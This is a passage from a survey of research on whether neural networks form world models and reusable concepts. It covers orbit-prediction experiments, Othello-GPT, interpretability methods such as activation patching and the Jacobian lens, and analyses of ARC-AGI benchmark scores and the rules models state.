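For another sample, the search returned $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. It returned a different formula for each of the five samples, and none resembled Newton's. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on predictions from an oracle, it found the correct law every time.

A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain almost no information about the planet's own mass. This could have made the task impossible, but Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true values of the force from each test system, so it only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting law wrongly had the force shrinking exponentially with distance.

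They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so a network whose predictions were mostly noise would also yield five unrelated ones. The results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it followed any other law.

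### The board inside Othello-GPT

The orbit result surprised people partly because earlier work had seemed to show that prediction does produce world models. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so remembering where each disc was placed isn't enough to work out which moves are legal. The network never received a picture of the board, but Beckmann and Queloz recount that its internal activity contained a record of which discs were where.

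The network also used this record. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that editing the record changed the network's behaviour, and that later work describes the network as first updating its board and then picking legal moves from it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models and reported that all had learned the board's layout.

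*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that many researchers now share a working definition of "world model" as a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Othello-GPT meets this definition. But a system can represent the state without understanding the laws that govern it, just as an astronomer could record the position and speed of every planet without knowing about gravity.

Vafa and colleagues ran their own test on Othello, with random labels for boards in place of squares. They tried five network designs, and each picked a legal move more than 99% of the time. The probe scores were much less impressive. The results for the transformer are also hard to reconcile with one another:

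| Transformer | Pre-trained on Othello | Not pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board (R-IB) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Different labels for different boards (D-IB) | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Correctly says which side has more discs | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Correctly says which half of the board has more black discs | 96.5% | 85.5% |

Judged by the probe's scores, pre-training on Othello taught the transformer nothing useful about the board, but it greatly improved the transformer's performance on new questions whose answers depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues report that models with higher probe scores tend to do better on such questions, but the comparison between the pre-trained transformer and an untrained network does not fit this pattern.

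The random labels may be part of the reason. Two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to get opposite labels as two boards that have nothing in common. A learner that tends to give similar boards similar labels will do badly on this test, though that tendency is sensible for most real questions about a board.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, and it often put discs in the wrong places while getting every legal move right. Before that, it had been trained only to predict the next move, so it had learned the distinctions that matter for that task. On the walker's strip, the networks did well with few squares and worse as the number grew to five. The transformer was consistently the weakest design.

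Researchers had already argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, and Vafa and colleagues see their results as support for this view. Both sides can be right, because a network might use many local rules to keep an accurate representation of the board, and use that representation to choose moves but not to learn something new.

### Three changes to the network

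Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had built and trained it.

Vafa and colleagues gave the network positions as tokens rather than numbers. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each one its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which intervals lie next to each other. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

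Liu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
2. They added small random errors to the past positions during training. Without this, the network's own errors built up until its planets fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They let the network use only the last two positions instead of the last hundred.

With the first two changes, the network came to represent orbits as Kepler did, by the shape of the ellipse. A linear formula applied to its internal activity accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's length, width and orientation. The same method accounted for only about 90% of the variation in the force. With the third change, it accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

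A little mechanics explains why two positions make such a difference. Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last step in a straight line. Gravity adds a correction, so if $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ a short time between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

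Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to compute the correction, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This is strong evidence that learning from data does not itself cause the failure, since the same kind of network, trained on the same kind of data, can come to represent forces. But the experiment is further from a rediscovery of Newton's law than its title suggests. Limiting the network to two positions builds in the physical assumption that the recent past determines the future, and leaves hardly any way to predict well without computing the force. The sun also had the same mass in every simulation, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must already know what a force is to look for one inside a network.

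Their network also predicted better with the longer history, even though it represented the force less accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to small errors. A developer who cared only about accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the Keplerian version. Vafa and colleagues' data may have favoured a Keplerian approach even more strongly. A planet as close to the sun as Mercury orbits it about twice in six months, so the force on the planet at one recorded moment is of little direct use for predicting its next recorded position.

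Success at a task, like accurate prediction, does not necessarily show that a system has learned how things work. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three systems that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings and use it to control simulated bodies. High reward did not imply a faithful simulation, particularly when the systems learned from images.

### What a failed test leaves open

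Vafa and colleagues' test changes the network it examines. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this change destroys what the test is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but first left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On solar systems outside the range of the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning also made distance and speed harder to estimate from the network's deeper layers.

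They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the sun's mass never varied. This is a fair criticism of the experiment on our own solar system, but it does not explain the strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with suns of different masses.

In a separate experiment with simulated supernovae, fine-tuning had the opposite effect and made the network look better than it was. The original network predicted the explosions badly, and the linear formula could not recover the energy from it, with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network something it had not learned before. A test that relies on fine-tuning can therefore overstate or understate what the original network had learned.

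Reading the force from an unchanged network can succeed by accident. The force depends on position, and a large network computes so many quantities from position that some combination of them may track the force. Internò and colleagues partly address this by showing that a linear formula applied directly to the input positions reaches a correlation of only 0.45. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter comparison. Their best formula for the law is also further from Newton's law than they suggest. It is $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term built from sines, and it lacks the product of the masses. In a simpler candidate from the same search, the force grows with distance. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) recommends testing any such formula on conditions that the search did not use, and checking it against extreme cases and the physical units.

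Even a perfect reading of the state from a network would show only that the network contains that information. Vafa and colleagues point out that it may be possible to read many different descriptions of the state from one network without learning which it uses. In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board and saw its predicted moves change. An equivalent test for orbits would alter the network's internal representation of the force and check whether the predicted path changes to match. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report doing this.

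Fine-tuning can't fully explain the failure, though. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave several orbit networks identical fine-tuning, with 25 known forces per orbit, and compared the directions of the predicted forces with the true ones. On a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is unrelated, a plain network scored 0.34. A network that had learned positions relative to the star, and had been trained to predict how its own representation of each planet would change, scored 0.54. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from what the networks had learned before it. Each score comes from one training run, and the direction is the easy part of the law because the force always points at the star.

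The network with the best force directions predicted the planets' future positions less accurately than another design, which compares the bodies in pairs and had less than half the average squared error.

A small experiment with language models shows most clearly that a system can fail a test even when it knows the relevant law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the missing values, and most of their answers were poor. All three could surely have written down Newton's formula if asked, since it appears in countless textbooks, but they failed to notice that it applied. Newer models may well notice, but knowing a law is still different from using it unprompted, just as a secretary can know Lena's citizenship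 without mentioning it.

Conversely, a system can find the right formula and still predict badly. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language models investigate invented worlds and have to state their laws. In one sample run, the world was flat and gravity weakened in proportion to distance instead of its square. The model found this and explained it by the way a field spreads out in two dimensions. But it missed that everything in that world also accelerated steadily northwards, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10.

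## Do networks hold reusable concepts inside?

A program could count pencils and geese with a single procedure for adding or with a separate one for each, and you could not tell which from its correct answers. With a single procedure, it could probably count teapots too, but with separate ones it may need a third. Researchers look inside networks for parts that work in many situations because such parts would help to explain how some networks succeed on combinations left out of their training.

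### How to look inside a network

Researchers usually study a transformer's hidden states and its attention heads. Each head is a small component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a large model has thousands of them.

The simplest way to look for a concept in a network is to fit a formula, called a probe, that predicts some property from the hidden state, as researchers did with the force in the orbit experiments. But a probe can find information that the network never uses.

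Researchers can test whether a network uses part of its hidden state by replacing that part, a method called activation patching. Suppose a model is answering the question about Lena's head of state. An experimenter runs the model on the same question about a Norwegian, saves part of the hidden state, and pastes it into the same place in the run about Lena. If the model now names Norway's head of state, that part of the hidden state evidently represented the country. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent the country elsewhere.

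A third method, ablation, removes a component to find out whether the model needs it. Removing enough of any network will ruin its answers, so a good experiment also removes other components for comparison.

### From words to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used these methods to study how Llama 3 70B follows a simple rule. The model receives two worked examples and has to complete a third:

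- lamp, river, lamp
- cloud, seven, cloud
- dog, green, …

The answer is "dog", because the third word always repeats the first. Yang and colleagues tested this rule, which they call ABA, and one other, ABB, in which the third word repeats the second. They picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, but the model still got 95% right. Psychologists had earlier used such sequences with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

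Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in order:

1. In the early layers, heads at the second "lamp" find the earlier "lamp" and bring over its position in the example, not its meaning. The hidden state now represents the word's role, A.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at the third word of each worked example and predict that another A comes next.
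3. In the later layers, heads find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "dog".

To test this account, they compared the prompt with a second one that follows the ABB rule: "river, lamp, lamp", "seven, cloud, cloud" and "green, dog, …". The answer is again "dog", and the worked examples again end in "lamp" and "cloud", but those words now have role B. If the early heads pass on words, pasting their output from the second prompt into the first should make no difference. If the heads pass on roles, the model should move towards "green", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

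Yang and colleagues measured this movement with

$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{green}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{dog}}) - (\ell_{\text{green}} - \ell_{\text{dog}})$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model gives a word before the replacement and $\ell^{*}$ is the score afterwards. A positive $s$ means that "green" has gained on "dog". The early and middle heads had this effect at the expected places in the prompt. For the later heads, the two prompts followed the same rule but had the last two words in the opposite order, and the replacement changed which word the model favoured.

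Removing the heads with the highest scores quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

This is strong evidence that the model has something like variables, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have. Nobody designed them into the network, and they are not perfectly abstract, because the hidden states kept some trace of the particular words. That may be one reason a model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter. The experiment covers only two rules, both about whether words are the same.

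### A country that the prompt never names

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looked for concepts that a model has to infer. One prompt reads "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the right continuation is "Beijing". The prompt includes neither the countries' names nor the rule that the second city in each pair is a capital. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, did well on this task when given 20 examples.

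The model could have learned to go directly from city to capital, without using a concept of the country. To test this, the researchers took hidden activity from a prompt that pairs universities with telephone codes and pasted it into a prompt that pairs cities with capitals. If the first prompt ends with a Canadian university and the second with Florence, a model that uses a general concept of the country should now favour Ottawa, which is not the answer to either prompt.

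Replacing the output of just two neighbouring heads made the predicted capital the model's first choice over 40% of the time. It ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time, up from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands. The same representation of the country could evidently lead to either a code or a capital.

With only two examples in the prompt, the replacement had little effect, even though the heads' activity already differed somewhat from country to country. A probe could have found the country in that activity before the model made much use of it. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism and was much less accurate, so size may matter too.

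### Words that a model could say

In those experiments, the researchers chose in advance which concept to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that needs no such choice. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it finds the directions in a hidden state that make a model more likely to say each word in its vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

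$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a slight change in the earlier state shifts the final one. Averaging over a thousand texts leaves the effects that hold across texts in general. The model's ordinary procedure for turning its last hidden state into words then gives a ranked list of the words the earlier state is ready to produce.

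When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on this list in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state and left everything else alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

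Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, by about 17% of its depth. This is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction simply contains some "8". If it did, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

The best test of reuse tried the same swap on many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may miss them. The lens also covers only concepts whose name is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two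 unrelated words.

These representations make up a small part of the hidden state, never more than 10% of its variation, and many tasks don't depend on them. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" as it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model therefore represents the fact that the passage is Spanish in at least two forms, and changing one doesn't change the other.

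When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest of these representations at every token, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text it had written.

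Gurnee and colleagues compare the shared representations to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

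In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can perform well even if it is badly organised. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the software made altered copies of the networks that produced them. Nobody had set out to breed the skull that this network draws. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the first one's layout, gave it random weights and trained it to copy the picture. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce the error.

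The two pictures look identical, but changing a single weight affects them very differently. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always spoils its symmetry.

A much simpler picture illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that brightness depends only on the horizontal position $x$, with zero in the middle. Two networks might compute

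$$b_1(x) = w\,|x| \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_2(x) = u\max(x,0) + v\max(-x,0)$$

If $u = v = w$, the two networks produce identical pictures. But doubling $w$ brightens both sides of the first picture, while doubling $u$ brightens only the right side of the second, because the second network has no single part that represents the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call this kind of organisation fractured, because the network has separate pieces for what should be one concept. They call a representation entangled if changing one thing also disturbs something unrelated, as when an image generator alters the trees while changing someone's hair colour. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce representations with both faults.

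Testing the skull networks' outputs could not have told them apart, because they produce the same picture, and that picture contains their response to every possible input. With a language model, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Inconsistent answers can still be a sign of fracture. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but said each time that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have acquired one procedure for adding, or its separate procedures may cover more cases.

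The comparison between the skulls does not show that gradient descent caused the difference. The evolved network inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, while the other network was trained directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary software to reproduce finished Picbreeder images directly. The resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals, so aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the training algorithm. A network that only has to draw one skull also gains nothing from a reusable concept of symmetry.

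### How models add

Researchers often cite arithmetic as an example of fracture. According to Kumar and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules, some of which apply only to numbers in a certain range. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 makes about 92.

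Such rules can still combine into an exact method. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the answer must end in 5, and the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But a model with hundreds of these rules may fail wherever it lacks one.

Later work is more encouraging. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," where the network has to work out that it should add 4. The network's average internal states for different amounts lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of size. Mixing the states for the smallest and largest amounts usually made the network add an amount in between. It had learned a quantity that it could vary rather than a separate rule for each amount, but it had trained only on this kind of task.

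Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, a large model, the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list in successively deeper layers, and replacing activations at those depths confirmed the order. Someone who understood the expression would work it out the same way. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a model could use narrow rules to get from 4 and 17 to 21 and still pass 21 to the next step in a general form.

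### When reusable parts develop

The skull network learned from a single picture, while Llama had met repetition among countless different words. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether this kind of variety makes the difference. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules and then changed the role that a network had assigned to the last word of the worked example:

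$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{e}_A + \mathbf{e}_B$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the hidden state at that word, and $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ are the average hidden states at that word under the two rules. If the network uses a general representation of the role, its answer should change to the one the other rule gives. Li and Webb measured this when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

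| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

So networks with similar accuracy could differ greatly inside, as the skull networks did. More variety in the training data made a reusable role much more likely. The networks with small vocabularies also developed such a role if training continued long after they had mastered the task. Even a network with no attention heads developed one when its training data were varied enough.

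In another experiment, Li and Webb gave some words a fixed role during training, so a network could rely on the word instead of the rule. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but hardly any answers flipped. Networks with 100 words failed when the test reversed the roles.

These results show that gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it does. The results also support part of the worry behind the hypothesis, because networks trained on data with little variety reached high accuracy without a role that Li and Webb could swap. A network with a low flip rate may still have a general rule in a form that this intervention misses. The small networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama and applied the rule to new words differently.

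Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing networks that differ in size, task and variety of training data. A large model probably has reusable representations of countries and of simple relations between words, but separate fragments for things that appeared in only a few contexts in its training data. Kumar and colleagues expect the fragments to matter most at the frontier of knowledge, where there is always little data to learn from.

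The remaining disagreement is over whether more data merges those fragments or only adds more. Experimenters could investigate this by repeating the swap of France for China with a concept from a young field of research. If one replacement changed the answers to many different questions about the concept, the model would be using a single representation to answer them all. If it changed only a few, the experimenters would still have to rule out that their method had missed part of the concept.

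## Do systems that solve abstraction puzzles use the intended ideas?

Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of most commercial models, so much of the evidence about whether these models form abstractions comes from giving them puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet created the best-known puzzles. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

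On Chollet's definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If one beginner reaches a certain standard at chess after 200 hours of practice and another reaches it after 5,000, the first learned more efficiently. A program that has played millions of practice games might beat both and still be less intelligent than either. To compare people with machines, a tester therefore needs tasks that neither has practised and that require only knowledge nearly everyone has.

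Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to meet these conditions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that people pick up very early, such as the idea that objects hold together or that one thing can be inside another. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solutions to other puzzles should not help.

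### One puzzle and three rules

The puzzle below is a smaller version of one from ConceptARC, a collection of easy ARC-style puzzles from 2023. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

1 1 0     0 0 0      0 4 4     0 0 0      6 6 6     ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 5 5  →  0 5 5      3 3 3  →  3 3 3      0 8 0  →  ? ? ?
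0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
2 2 0     0 0 0      7 0 0     0 0 0      2 2 0     ? ? ?
```

The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. In the test grid, that leaves the single cyan square (8) in the middle.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the original puzzle and asked them to state its rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave a rule that sorts the shapes by size, breaks ties using the digits, and removes the first two.

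Gemini's rule also fits both examples above. In the first, all the objects are the same size, so the rule removes those with the lowest digits, 1 and 2. In the second, it removes the two smallest objects. But in the test grid it removes the cyan and red objects and leaves the magenta bar at the top, which is wrong. The rule also failed on the original test grid. It is a shortcut because it depends on the order of the digits, which are arbitrary labels for colours.

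OpenAI's o3 produced a rule that removes every object of the smallest size. This rule doesn't fit the examples, because it would remove everything from the first grid.

### From 20% to nearly 100%

A 2020 competition on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, drew 913 teams. The winning program got about 20% right by searching through combinations of operations that its programmers had written. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's competition winner reached about 54%, partly by training its model further on each puzzle's examples before answering. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of o3 scored 76% with little reasoning and 88% with much more.

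ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, has since made the test harder twice:

| Version | What it added | Early result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | One new rule to find in each puzzle | About 20% (2020 competition) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules at once or in sequence, and symbols to interpret | 24% (2025 competition) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
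| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the newest version, a set of 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told what the controls do or how to win, so they have to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier ones, so the games test composition as well as abstraction.

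A player's score depends on how many moves it makes. If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ moves and the system takes a larger number $a$, the system scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

on that level. A system that completed every level in twice as many moves as the person would therefore score only 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the system doesn't complete score zero. The 0.50% for Opus 4.6 was the best result of any leading model at the release, after ARC Prize revised the scoring. It does not mean that Opus 4.6 solved one game in 200.

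ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels.

Scores rose quickly after the release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. An EconoTimes article (2026) still cited both in late October.

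### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

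| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra itself had to discover, for example, that a certain square rotates a piece. The adapter keeps such a discovery available a hundred moves later, when Astra needs to combine it with another. Astra therefore finds the rules itself but depends partly on the harness to combine them, so the title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far.

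A different kind of harness can supply part of the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for a few of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize attributes such gains to strategies that people had built into the harness, and that helped only where they suited the game.

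Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use. Two such settings had already raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The low scores of early 2026 therefore probably understated what the models could work out.

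The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the people who played the games could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

By that measure, Astra learns new games more efficiently than people do. But the measure counts only moves in the game. It leaves out what the system knew and had practised beforehand, which Chollet's definition includes, and it leaves out computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one completed.

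Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In another harness, which let it write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It wrote separate programs for finding a path, combat and predicting the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. This looks like a world model made of separate parts. However, ARC Prize picked out these examples, so we can't tell from them how often Astra found the rules that the designers had in mind.

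### Which rules did the models use?

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC to measure directly whether models use the intended ideas. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in total. They gave the tests to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, once as digits and once as images. The models had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words.

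The researchers then put each rule into one of three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the examples but uses some other idea, as Gemini's did in the puzzle above. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. For comparison, the researchers also classified rules people had written in an earlier study, in which everyone saw the puzzles as images.

The table below gives the results for models that received digits and could run Python programs. Its last three columns break down only the correct grids.

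| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of its correct grids. A wrong rule can produce a correct grid by luck. In one puzzle, the answer was always a line at the top or on the right, so a rule that ignored the relevant idea would be right about half the time.

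Some unintended rules were ingenious. In one puzzle, the solver had to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule doesn't use the idea that one thing can lie underneath another, but it worked in the examples and would have worked in all three tests, because a partly covered shape has gaps. It would fail with a shape that was thin to begin with.

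The models' wording supports the same conclusion. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

The figures for people are uncertain because they leave out the 19% of correct answers for which people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If we include these answers, the share with a clearly intended rule falls from 91% to 74%, about the same as for o3. Some of the unclear rules were probably intended, but the real gap could be considerably smaller than the one in the table.

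People also could not use the digits as a shortcut, because they saw only colours. Nobody has tested whether they would if given the puzzles as numbers. This affects the comparison with people but not how to interpret the models' ARC scores, because nearly all ARC tests give models the same digits.

Accuracy fell sharply with images. Without Python, o3 dropped from 77% to 6%. Python helped, probably because the models used it to analyse the pictures, but o3 still got only 29% right. The rules the models stated suggest that they were better at forming abstractions from images than their accuracy indicates. The next table gives the share of all 480 tests in which each model produced the correct grid and the share in which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The shares of intended rules for digits are calculated from Beger and colleagues' figures for correct and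 incorrect grids.

| | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid more often than they found the intended idea, so their accuracy overstates their ability to find it. Accuracy understates that ability when the puzzles were given as images, because all three models found the idea more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a single misplaced square makes the whole answer wrong.

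Claude is an exception with digits. It found the intended rule slightly more often than it gave a correct grid, partly because the scoring rejected correct grids in the wrong format. Accepting those grids would raise its accuracy from 55% to 59%.

These results depend on whether the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. The rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of cases, which is encouraging, but a model could also make up a rule to fit a grid it had found another way. The models were also not very consistent. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases.

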